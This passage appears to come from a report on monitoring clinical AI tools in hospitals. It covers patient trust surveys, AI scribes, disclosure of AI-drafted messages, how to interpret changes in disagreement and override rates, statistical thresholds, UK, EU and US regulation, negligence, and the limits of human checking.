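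A test for which the hospital knows every answer makes better use of a clinician's time than routine work does. At an ADR of 28.4%, an endoscopist has to perform about 350 colonoscopies to find adenomas in 100 patients, and nobody knows how many of the other patients had adenomas that were missed. But if one endoscopist's test score dropped from 85 to 75 out of 100, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points, more than the drop itself, so the test is better at tracking a department than a person.

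A video test covers only part of the job. The endoscopist does not have to steer the camera, wash the bowel wall or look behind folds, so the test cannot measure how often they miss a polyp because they never brought it into view. This matters less in radiology, where the real task is also to find something on a screen. But in any specialty a test measures ability, not everyday effort, so a department still needs sessions with the AI turned off to detect whether its staff have become less careful, as the Polish endoscopists may have.

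## Patients' trust and the care relationship

Patients usually learn about a clinical AI tool, if at all, from the clinician who acts on its output. A patient having a chest X-ray may trust the radiologist, distrust the hospital for buying an AI tool to detect pneumothorax, and have no opinion of the tool itself. If the hospital asks patients only about "trust in AI", it will not find out whether their trust in the clinician, the hospital or the tool has changed.

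### The clinician, the hospital and the tool

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey in Singapore, 95% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in physicians, compared with 88% for technology and 83% for the health care system. Trust is lower when people are asked about AI doing a specific job. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of about 13,500 patients, 43.6% trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis.

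The best evidence on patients' trust in the hospital comes from *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025), a survey of 2,039 US adults in mid-2023. About 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. People with high general trust in the health system had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. For example, if 20% of people with low general trust believed it would, about 52% of people with high general trust would believe the same. The odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly were about a third lower among people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care than among those who had not.

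Knowing more about AI made no significant difference, although the survey measured this knowledge with a single true-or-false question. A leaflet about algorithms will probably do little to reassure patients who already distrust a hospital for other reasons.

### Trusting a doctor and relying on one

The philosopher Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Reliance here includes depending on anything that behaves predictably, not just acting on a tool's output. Immanuel Kant's habits, for example, were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will and giving them some discretion over something you care about, so they can betray you and not just disappoint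 you.

A patient who trusts a doctor expects the doctor to think about the case and to want it to go well. Suppose an AI tool for detecting pneumothorax flags nothing, and the doctor tells the patient that the X-ray is clear without looking at it. The answer may be correct, but the patient wrongly believes that a doctor has examined the image, and nobody has considered it alongside the patient's account of the pain. One man interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted to be told about AI so that he would know the opinion was the physician's own but that AI had influenced it.

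The patient's own account is especially important in mental health care. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare*, Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 102 people, including adolescent patients, caregivers and clinicians, about software that infers mood or behaviour from phones and wearables. Participants warned that such software can misclassify people and damage their relationship with the clinician if it ignores context and what an experience means to the patient.

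Other patients chiefly want the best result. A heart patient quoted in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* wanted to know whether the result was good or bad and was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". Another participant in the prostate cancer study said that he doesn't ask a plumber which tools he uses. (The comparison has a weakness, because anyone can see whether a tap still drips, but a patient often cannot tell whether a diagnosis was right.)

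The strongest support for this view is that a doctor's own judgement can make the result worse. The dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied, for example, would have been right more often if they had always adopted the AI's rating. A patient with a suspicious mole has good reason to prefer a doctor who always adopts it.

Baier's distinction is consistent with this. A doctor of good will who knew that the tool was better at judging moles would usually follow it, but would still have to decide whether it suited this patient, listen for anything the image could not show, and be honest about where the answer came from. Passing on the tool's output is compatible with trust if the doctor has judged it sound enough to pass on, but leading the patient to think that the doctor worked out the answer betrays that trust.

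### How people rate doctors who use AI

Most experiments on patients' trust ask members of the public to imagine a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label named AI as the source, alone or with a human physician.

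To test opinions of the doctors themselves, the same team then showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025). Participants rated the doctors' trustworthiness at an average of 3.88 out of 5 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. Administrative software plays no part in diagnosis, so people may have been reacting more to the mention of AI than to how the doctor used it.

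*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) found a larger effect among 1,762 US adults. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to seek help from a doctor averaged 0.50 when the doctor's profile did not mention AI, 0.34 when it said the doctor used AI moderately, 0.30 when it said the doctor used AI extensively, and 0.63 when it said the doctor did not use AI. In the advertisement study, the largest fall in willingness to make an appointment was about 0.12 on the same scale. The wording may explain some of the difference, because Chen and Cui's profiles gave ChatGPT as an example and said the doctor used AI to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments.

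In the second experiment of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 570 people in Germany imagined four eye consultations in which the doctor used AI. The experiment varied whether the AI highlighted features in the images or suggested a diagnosis, and whether the doctor looked at its output together with the images or only after making an independent assessment. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

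| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlighted features, output seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlighted features, doctor judged first | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, output seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, doctor judged first | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Trust was significantly lower when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis together with the images than in any other condition. A suggested diagnosis did not lower trust when the doctor judged first. In their written answers, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, which is roughly what automation bias means. They seem to have wanted a doctor who had reached their own judgement, as Baier's account would predict.

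Participants were 25 years old on average, although several of the eye diseases mainly affect older people. Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust did, perhaps because every imagined consultation ended with a worrying result that needed action.

The participants in all these experiments rated doctors they did not know. Heart patients in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said AI would not change their opinion of their physician, which rested on years of personal contact. The experimental findings may therefore apply more to a first appointment than to a long relationship.

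### AI note-taking during the consultation

Note-drafting software could improve the relationship, because a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) sent observers into 169 consultations with nine clinicians in Singapore. Clinicians looked directly at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the software and 69.6% without it, and consultations took about as long either way. The clinicians were experienced users who chose which sessions to have observed, so these results are probably close to the best case.

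*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) linked routine patient surveys to notes from 14 American emergency departments. With AI note-taking, 82.0% of patients gave the top rating for "Doctors took the time to listen", compared with 76.6% without it. The share giving the top rating for how likely they were to recommend the clinician did not differ significantly (77.6% with AI note-taking and 75.0% without).

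The gap in listening scores remained when the researchers compared each clinician's AI-assisted visits with that clinician's other visits, so they conclude that the tool itself accounts for the gap. But clinicians chose when to use the tool, and Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have avoided it with patients who were intoxicated, could not communicate or had something sensitive to disclose. Those patients might have felt less listened to whether or not the tool was used.

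Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, analysed 8,120 surveys from outpatient clinics and found a small improvement on one of six measures, satisfaction with the time spent with the clinician (p = 0.033). If the software had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one statistically significant result about one time in four. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, found no change in satisfaction scores. A completed randomised study with surveys after each visit, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (ISRCTN, 2026), should provide firmer evidence.

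Satisfaction scores also don't show what patients withhold. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 New York patients who had experienced AI note-taking. About 75% were comfortable with their doctor using it, but 35% said they would censor themselves on mental health, 41% on sexual health and 51% on illegal activity. A patient who conceals drug use because the visit is being recorded may get the wrong prescription.

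### Measures a hospital could use

Hospitals can measure patients' trust in their doctors with a validated questionnaire that does not mention AI, such as the Wake Forest Physician Trust Scale. Its ten statements about the patient's own doctor cover loyalty to the patient's interests, competence, honesty and overall trust. Questionnaires for clinicians don't fit because their questions are about using the software. A hospital could give the scale to a sample of patients before a tool goes live and again every year. The statements stay the same, so the answers remain comparable, but the scale cannot show why a score has changed.

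After a visit, a hospital can ask patients short, separate questions about the doctor, the hospital and the tool. It could ask whether the doctor considered their individual circumstances, whether they trust the hospital to use AI responsibly, and whether anybody told them that AI was involved. It can match the answers to its own records of which visits used AI, as Kashiouris and colleagues did, so it doesn't have to rely on patients knowing whether AI was used.

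Refusals show how patients behave, but they depend heavily on how staff ask for consent. In a study by Lawrence and colleagues, 81.6% of patients consented to the use of note-taking software after a brief description, compared with 55.3% when the description included details of the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. Some clinicians also said they used a "gut feeling" to identify patients who would not like the tool.

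To interpret its refusal rate, a hospital needs to record how many patients staff asked and what they told them. Suppose one clinic has 1,000 patients but asks only the 600 whom staff expect to agree, explains the tool in a sentence, and gets 30 refusals (5%). Another clinic asks all 1,000 of its patients, explains the tool fully, and gets 200 refusals (20%). The first clinic's lower rate does not show that it has earned more trust.

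Complaints are too rare to measure trust. Patients cannot complain about a tool they have never heard of, so complaints may well rise when a hospital starts telling people about its AI. Each complaint is still worth reading, because one detailed account of a doctor repeating a wrong output can reveal a fault that averages would not show.

Interviews can help explain survey results. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits with AI note-taking. About 74% wanted their clinician to use it again and 19% did not, but the researchers did not ask why. Some patients may object to being recorded and others to a bad note, and these problems need different remedies. A hospital could find out which problem it has by interviewing a dozen patients who refused.

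### Missing answers and differences between groups

Shah and colleagues could not calculate a response rate, and 60% of their respondents were aged 70 or over. Their survey went only to English-speaking patients whose visit had included the tool, so it left out patients who had declined its use. None of the 39 patients Tan and colleagues asked about the software reported discomfort, but doctors could exclude patients they considered unsuitable, such as those who had just received a poor prognosis.

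Response bias can also hide part of a change in trust. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients trust their doctor, and half of them return the survey, compared with a quarter of the other 200. The hospital receives 400 trusting replies and 50 distrusting ones, so measured trust is 89% instead of 80%. If true trust then falls to 70% and the response rates stay the same, measured trust falls to 82%, a drop of under seven points instead of ten.

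Many patients don't know whether AI was used in their care. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Since most US hospitals now use AI in some form, some of the 37% are probably mistaken. When they say how much they trust their care, they are describing trust in care they believe to be free of AI.

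Differences between groups in attitudes to clinical AI are not consistent from place to place. Pew Research Center found that 86% of white adults wanted to be told if AI was used to make a diagnosis, compared with 72% of Hispanic and 64% of Black adults. In *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, a study of NHS eye screening, Black and Asian respondents viewed AI less positively than white respondents. But at Stanford, Asian patients were the most likely to find AI note-taking helpful. Women were less favourable than men in several of these studies, including Stanford's, where 76% of women and 84% of men wanted the tool used again.

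A hospital therefore needs to break down its own results by patient group, and it may need to survey more people from smaller groups. Only 90 of the Stanford respondents were Black, so the margin of error on their rating of the tool's helpfulness is about nine percentage points. Interviews in patients' own languages would reach some of the people an English-language email misses.

### When telling patients lowers the score

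A hospital's satisfaction score might fall after it starts telling patients that a language model drafts replies to their messages. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer, each written by either physicians or GPT-3.5. The researchers labelled each reply as the work of the doctor or of AI, or gave it no label, regardless of who had written it, so some of the labels were false.

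| | Satisfied with the reply |
|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 85.0% |
| A human wrote it | 75.6% |
| Label named AI | 78.0% |
| Label named the doctor | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |

People preferred the replies written by AI, probably because they were longer and more detailed, but were less satisfied with replies they thought AI had written. On a five-point scale, AI authorship raised satisfaction by 0.30 points. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as the doctor's, and by 0.09 compared with no label. Author and label did not interact significantly, so their effects can be added. A truthfully labelled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than a truthfully labelled human one, and leaving the AI reply unlabelled would add another 0.09.

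Cavalier and colleagues found that patients preferred messages they believed came from their clinician, and suggest that patients therefore do not experience automation bias. This goes beyond the evidence, because the study measured satisfaction and did not test whether people would follow wrong advice.

Concealing that AI wrote a reply would raise the score by leaving patients with a false belief. People were about equally satisfied with an unlabelled reply and one labelled as the doctor's, which suggests that they assume a person wrote it unless told otherwise. If so, omitting the label misleads them much as a false label would. The higher score measures patients' trust in a doctor they wrongly believe wrote to them.

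Baier proposed testing trust by asking, roughly, whether it would survive if both sides knew what the other was depending on. Trust that lasts only while the patient does not know about the AI fails this test. Cavalier and colleagues add that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, and that hiding it widens an existing imbalance of power. A patient who does not know that AI was used to write a message cannot ask whether the doctor checked it. Patients may also find out later. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions one who was disappointed to discover she had been corresponding with a chatbot.

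Staff can be open with patients about AI without announcing every piece of software. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried that disclosure would overwhelm patients, and a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. In the Pew survey, 81% of respondents wanted to be told about AI that makes a diagnosis, compared with 56% for AI that schedules appointments. Whatever the law requires, a hospital has the strongest reason to disclose AI use when patients would otherwise assume that a person judged their case or wrote to them.

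The fall in the score is then partly a correction, because the earlier figure included trust that rested on a mistake. That makes the earlier figure a poor target. Public opinion may also have changed. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reported that the share of US adults open to AI in their care had dropped from 52% in 2024 to 42%. If the hospital introduces disclosure one clinic at a time, comparing those clinics with the ones still waiting will show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The hospital will need about 2,800 replies in each period to detect a drop from 81% to 78%, by the formula used for colonoscopy in the previous section.

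The hospital also needs to find out what patients object to. If they fear that doctors no longer think for themselves, managers should check whether that is true. If doctors do form their own view first, telling patients so may restore some trust, as it did in the experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues. If they don't, the hospital needs to change how doctors work before it changes what patients are told. If patients object to a company holding their data, as 59% of those surveyed by Lawrence and colleagues did, the hospital needs to address this in its contract with the supplier, as doctors can do little about it.

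The disclosure statement that people like best can still deceive patients. When Cavalier and colleagues asked people to rank five disclosure statements, the most popular said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That would have overstated the doctor's role in their experiment, where the model wrote the AI replies and physicians made minimal changes.

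## From a warning sign to a decision

The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a hospital that has used a pneumothorax tool for a year when radiologists' rate of disagreement with it rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The College suggests that the department review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. The tool may have got worse, the patient population may have changed, or radiologists may have started to reject correct results, and each cause needs a different remedy.

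The department should first check whether the rise could be due to chance. If each audit covered 100 X-rays, the counts were 3 and 8, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. If each covered 500, the counts were 15 and 40, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 1,000.

The type of disagreement can suggest the cause. If nearly all the extra disagreements are flags that radiologists rejected, the tool may be producing more false alarms. If most are pneumothoraces that radiologists reported without a flag, the tool may be missing more of them.

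### Check the product first

It makes sense to rule out a fault in the product before questioning anyone, because a fault affects every user and can make competent staff look careless. The department can also check for one quickly by plotting the disagreements by week and by scanner, then comparing the plot with the dates of any updates.

British hospitals should already have some of this information. Regulations that took effect in October 2024 require them to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must include the current version and the year it was installed. A year is too vague for this purpose, so a department should record the exact date, as well as the exact dates of updates to its scanners.

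In the College's case, a mammography upgrade tripled an AI tool's recall rate, which shows why users should not be suspected first. Suppose readers at such a site recall 40 of every 1,000 women both before and after the upgrade.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations the AI flags | 160 | 480 |
| Flags that readers reject | 125 | 442 |
| Women recalled without a flag | 5 | 2 |
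| Disagreement rate | 13% | 44% |

The readers have made the same decisions, but they now reject three and a half times as many flags. If a manager concluded that they had lost trust in the AI and trained them to follow it, that could cause hundreds of needless recalls. At the real site, the upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images. A new flagging threshold for the upgraded system brought recalls back to the expected level and kept sensitivity high.

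A hospital can also test an update without involving users, by running the same old scans through both versions of the software. In another of the College's case studies, a department did this with a tool that measures lung nodules. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up plan.

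If the software and scanners have not changed, the mix of patients may have. Suppose radiologists disagree with the tool on 2% of X-rays taken standing and 12% of those taken lying down, which are harder to read. If 10% of patients are lying down, the overall rate is 3%. If the department starts to take X-rays from intensive care and that share rises to 60%, the overall rate becomes 8%, although neither the tool nor the radiologists have changed. Calculating the rate separately for each position would show that the two rates are still 2% and 12%.

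### Then the workflow, then the users

A fault in the workflow can also raise the disagreement rate. If a slow network delayed the tool's results until after radiologists had written their reports, they would disagree with it more often because they were working without it. Comparing the times of each result and report would show whether this had happened. The audit itself may also be at fault. If a computer searches reports for the word "pneumothorax" and a new template uses different wording, the audit will count some agreements as disagreements.

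If the product and workflow checks find nothing, the department should look at how people use the tool. New staff may not know its limits, or a widely discussed error may have made everyone suspicious of it. Radiologists may also have become better at spotting its mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, the department can have an expert read the disputed X-rays without seeing the tool's or the radiologist's answer. If the radiologists were right in 35 of the 40 disagreements, telling them to override the tool less would harm patients.

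Following this order need not delay protecting patients. If the tool may be missing collapsed lungs, the department can add a second reader the same day and look for the cause afterwards. It can also change the order if nearly all the extra disagreements come from one person, though it should still check whether that person sees unusual patients.

### When disagreement falls

A fall from 8% to 3% can mean either that the tool has improved or that staff now defer to it more. The table shows both possibilities for 1,000 X-rays, each with a yes-or-no answer.

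| | Before | Better tool | More deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Errors that staff correct | 70 | 23 | 25 |
| Right outputs that staff reject | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Disagreement rate | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Final errors | 30 | 14 | 70 |

When staff disagree with an AI tool less often than before, the tool may have improved, the cases may have become easier, or staff may be checking less. A fixed test set can help to distinguish these explanations. The hospital keeps a few hundred old X-rays whose correct answers it knows and runs them through the tool after every update. If the tool's score has not improved, a better tool is an unlikely explanation. A blind review of recent cases where staff agreed with the tool can then help to show whether the cases became easier or staff are checking less.

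### Setting the thresholds

The College leaves it to each hospital's governance meetings to set thresholds for action in proportion to clinical risk and workload. A department needs a baseline before it can set a threshold. Suppose it audits 500 X-rays a month and the usual disagreement rate is 3%, or 15 cases. The monthly count will vary by chance, so the department has to decide what count should trigger an investigation.

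| Investigate at | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of detecting a rise to 5% in one month | Chance of detecting a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 disagreements | 1 month in 33 | About 70% | Over 99% |
| 27 disagreements | 1 month in 350 | About 37% | About 99% |

Either limit would catch the rise in the College's example, but the lower one is better at detecting smaller changes. The choice therefore depends on how much harm a missed change could do. For a tool that finds collapsed lungs, a false alarm every three years is acceptable in return for earlier warning. For one that sorts routine follow-up scans, the higher limit may be enough. Cumulative-sum charts involve the same trade-off.

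A department can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that a weak signal leads only to a quick check. The College mentions enhanced monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses. A department might arrange them like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One month at or above 23 | The tool's named owner checks versions, scanners and case mix within a week |
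| Two such months in a row, or one at or above 27 | Experts review the disagreements and a random sample of agreements |
| Experts confirm a fault in one group of patients or one scanner | The department stops using the tool there, tells staff and contacts the supplier |
| Serious harm is likely and a partial restriction would not prevent it | The clinical director suspends the tool |

A single serious case can justify suspending the tool, even if the monthly count is low. But suspension also has risks, because patients lose the tool's benefits and staff who have used it for a year may perform worse without it. The hospital should decide in advance who will cover the extra work and what evidence it would need to switch the tool back on.

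### Forty clinicians and two false alarms

Testing each clinician separately produces far more false alarms than testing the department as a whole. Suppose a hospital tests 40 clinicians every three months, comparing each one's override rate with their own earlier rate. It raises an alarm when a change is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a change that large 5% of the time. If nobody's behaviour has changed, the hospital should expect two false alarms per cycle (40 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one is 87%. Over a year, about seven of the 40 clinicians would trigger at least one false alarm.

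Suppose two of the 40 clinicians have changed, and the test has a 50% chance of detecting each. On average, it will raise one true alarm and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of the clinicians it flags will not have changed.

A stricter test that divides the 5% threshold by 40 would cut the chance of any false alarm in a cycle to about 5%. But if the original test would detect a change half the time, the stricter one would detect it only one time in ten. Requiring an alarm in two consecutive cycles is a reasonable compromise if the possible harm is small enough to allow a three-month wait.

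### Targets and individual monitoring

Override rates become less informative when managers turn them into targets. Suppose a department has 1,000 cases and the tool is wrong in 50. Staff correct 10 of its errors and reject 10 right outputs, which gives an override rate of 2% and 50 final errors. A manager worried about automation bias asks for a rate of at least 5%. The easiest way to comply is to reject 30 more outputs. If those outputs were right, the department meets its target but final errors rise to 80. A maximum override rate would instead encourage staff to accept doubtful outputs. It is safer to judge the department by how many patients got the right answer.

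Monitoring individual clinicians is unfair if it ignores differences in their work. A radiologist who covers nights may see sicker patients and poorer images than a colleague who works days. Figures for one person are also imprecise, so routine reports should cover the whole department. Each clinician should be the first to see their own results.

Complete confidentiality would be hard to defend, however. If reviewers find that a doctor has repeatedly followed obviously wrong advice and patients have been harmed, the hospital has to act. The fairest arrangement is to tell staff in advance that confirmed harm, but not a statistical alarm, can start the hospital's ordinary process for clinical concerns. The doctor should be able to see the cases and respond, and reviewers should check how colleagues handled similar cases.

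### Who must act in the UK

Manufacturers are legally required to monitor their medical devices after sale. Stronger rules have applied in Great Britain since June 2025 (the College's guidance wrongly gives October 2024). The College advises hospitals to ask the manufacturer for a summary of its surveillance plan, and to ask whether it retests the tool after updates and tells customers about incidents at other sites. If a hospital buys the tool through another company's platform, it also needs to know which company does what.

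These rules cover only medical devices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that none of the 27 AI note-taking products in use was regulated as a medical device. A hospital using one cannot assume that the supplier has a device manufacturer's surveillance duties, so it has to write equivalent duties into the contract.

Hospitals must keep the inventory of imaging software described above, and the DCB0160 standard also requires NHS organisations to manage the clinical risks of the health software they deploy. Most of the College's other recommendations are professional advice. They include appointing someone responsible for monitoring and reporting incidents and near misses through the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's system for problems with medicines and devices. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, an official call for evidence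 found that many clinicians did not know the scheme covers AI devices.

More duties may follow from the recommendations that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) made to the government in September 2026. The 44 recommendations include contracts that clearly divide responsibility between manufacturers and healthcare providers, and better sharing of safety information (Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). The Commission said on its page that the government would respond, and *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Weightmans, says the government backed the recommendations in full. They remain advice until ministers or regulators put them into force.

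### The EU and the United States

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for medical AI start later than many of its other provisions. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals must assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act, follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

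The Act's 2024 text applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028, so a hospital should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date. Gitau (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not settle how to divide responsibility between clinician, hospital and developer when a patient is harmed.

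US hospitals have fewer binding duties specific to AI. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device, including software that counts as one, may have caused. In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment and how users' behaviour affects results, but this request creates no obligations. The FDA also lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes. A tool can therefore change substantially without a new application, which is another reason for hospitals to log versions.

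In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommend that hospitals monitor tools after deployment, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation merely for not following it.

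### Negligence claims

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against NHS hospitals in England, issued guidance on AI in 2026. It expects patients to sue the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than the AI's developer. It calls AI "relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks hospitals to report potential claims early, but gives no count of claims in which AI was a suspected factor. According to the guidance, no court judgment has yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians using AI. The law firm Weightmans also expected that coroners' reports raising concerns about AI were still to come.

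For now, existing law is the best guide. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on harm from AI in July 2026. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains what that statement means for medicine. Courts will probably continue to ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the clinician did, and whether that opinion stands up to logical analysis. A hospital trust keeps its duty of care when it uses AI, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool.

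Clinicians can be negligent if they misuse AI, for example by failing to check its output, or if they don't use it. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who ignores, without good reason, a system that is effective at finding cancers. Always accepting or always rejecting an AI tool's output is therefore not legally safe.

Some injured patients may have nobody to sue. A doctor who reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong was not negligent. The patient could try to claim against the manufacturer, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may not treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, such as a scanner. The Law Commission plans to review the definition of a product. In the call for evidence that Mondaq describes, 77% to 88% of respondents in every group said the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps.

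Good monitoring records can help a hospital defend a claim. NHS Resolution recommends recording which version of the tool was in use, the thresholds for detecting drift, who can change them, how staff escalate concerns, and clinicians' reasons for following or overriding the tool's advice. The same records could count against a hospital that saw disagreement rise to 8% and did nothing. Hospitals should therefore set only thresholds they have the staff to act on.

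### Is a clinician in the loop enough?

Many safety plans rely on clinicians to catch the AI's errors. Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, argues that hospitals cannot depend on this because "we humans are terrible at vigilance" and there are not enough people to do the checking (Becker's Health IT (2026)). The experiments on automation bias support his concern about vigilance, and Sánchez adds that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Checking 10,000 AI-written record summaries a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or the time of about three full-time employees.

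A checker can also notice an error and still fail to stop it. In 2025 a healthy man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening because an AI-generated summary in his record falsely said he had diabetes. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, a post on the blog rationals, quotes the NHS explanation that a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft, got distracted and saved the original version by mistake. Software that kept uncorrected drafts out of the record might have prevented this, whereas more vigilance might not have.

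Michael Pfeffer, the chief information officer at Stanford Health Care, told the same meeting that people cannot check every summary and citation, and do not always need to. He considers a human essential when somebody has to act, for example by giving fluids to a patient the AI has identified as deteriorating. This would focus staff time where it matters, but if the AI misses the deterioration, nobody is prompted to act.

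Gitau argues instead that hospitals can design oversight to keep people active. Software could display confidence levels and make it easy to disagree, clinicians could explicitly confirm recommendations before they enter the record, and hospitals could audit errors and maintain staff expertise. Gitau does not test these proposals, and clinicians could easily start confirming recommendations out of habit, without reviewing them.

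As the objection says, a clinician is not a complete safeguard, but human checks can still be useful. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 summaries contain a serious error and staff catch 60, leaving 40 in patients' records. The supplier then improves the software so that only 10 summaries contain a serious error. Staff now see errors so rarely that they catch only 20% of them, but patients are safer because only eight get through. If a faulty update later brings back the 100 errors and staff still catch only 20%, 80 will get through, twice as many as at the start.

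A hospital should therefore measure how many errors its checkers catch and add safeguards that do not depend on their attention, such as an automatic comparison of drug names with the prescription record. It also needs to monitor the software separately, because staff who rarely see an error are less likely to notice a faulty update.

One good reason to keep a clinician responsible is that public support for AI in healthcare depends partly on human oversight, as the Commission found, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). But it can be unfair for a hospital to give a doctor hundreds of outputs to approve and then blame the doctor for missing an error in one. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, argues that doctors should not automatically be held liable when a tool that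 somebody else developed, supplied or introduced contributes to harm (eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*). A hospital that relies on clinicians to check the AI has to give them enough time to do it.

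## Improvement measures and the evidence for them

If an investigation has ruled out faults in the product and the workflow, the hospital has to change how people work. Reducing over-reliance tends to increase under-reliance, and vice versa. A measure that makes clinicians warier of a tool will probably also lead them to reject some of its correct advice, so a hospital needs to measure both kinds of mistake before and after any change. The evidence is best for over-reliance, which researchers have studied in randomised experiments on written cases. For skill loss and patients' trust, hospitals mostly have to rely on judgement.

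### Judging the case before seeing the output

One remedy for over-reliance is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the tool's output. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it interrupts automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have when people make a single decision. The same paper cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing measures failed. The measures helped least with participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People who want to save effort can presumably enter a token answer and wait for the tool's.

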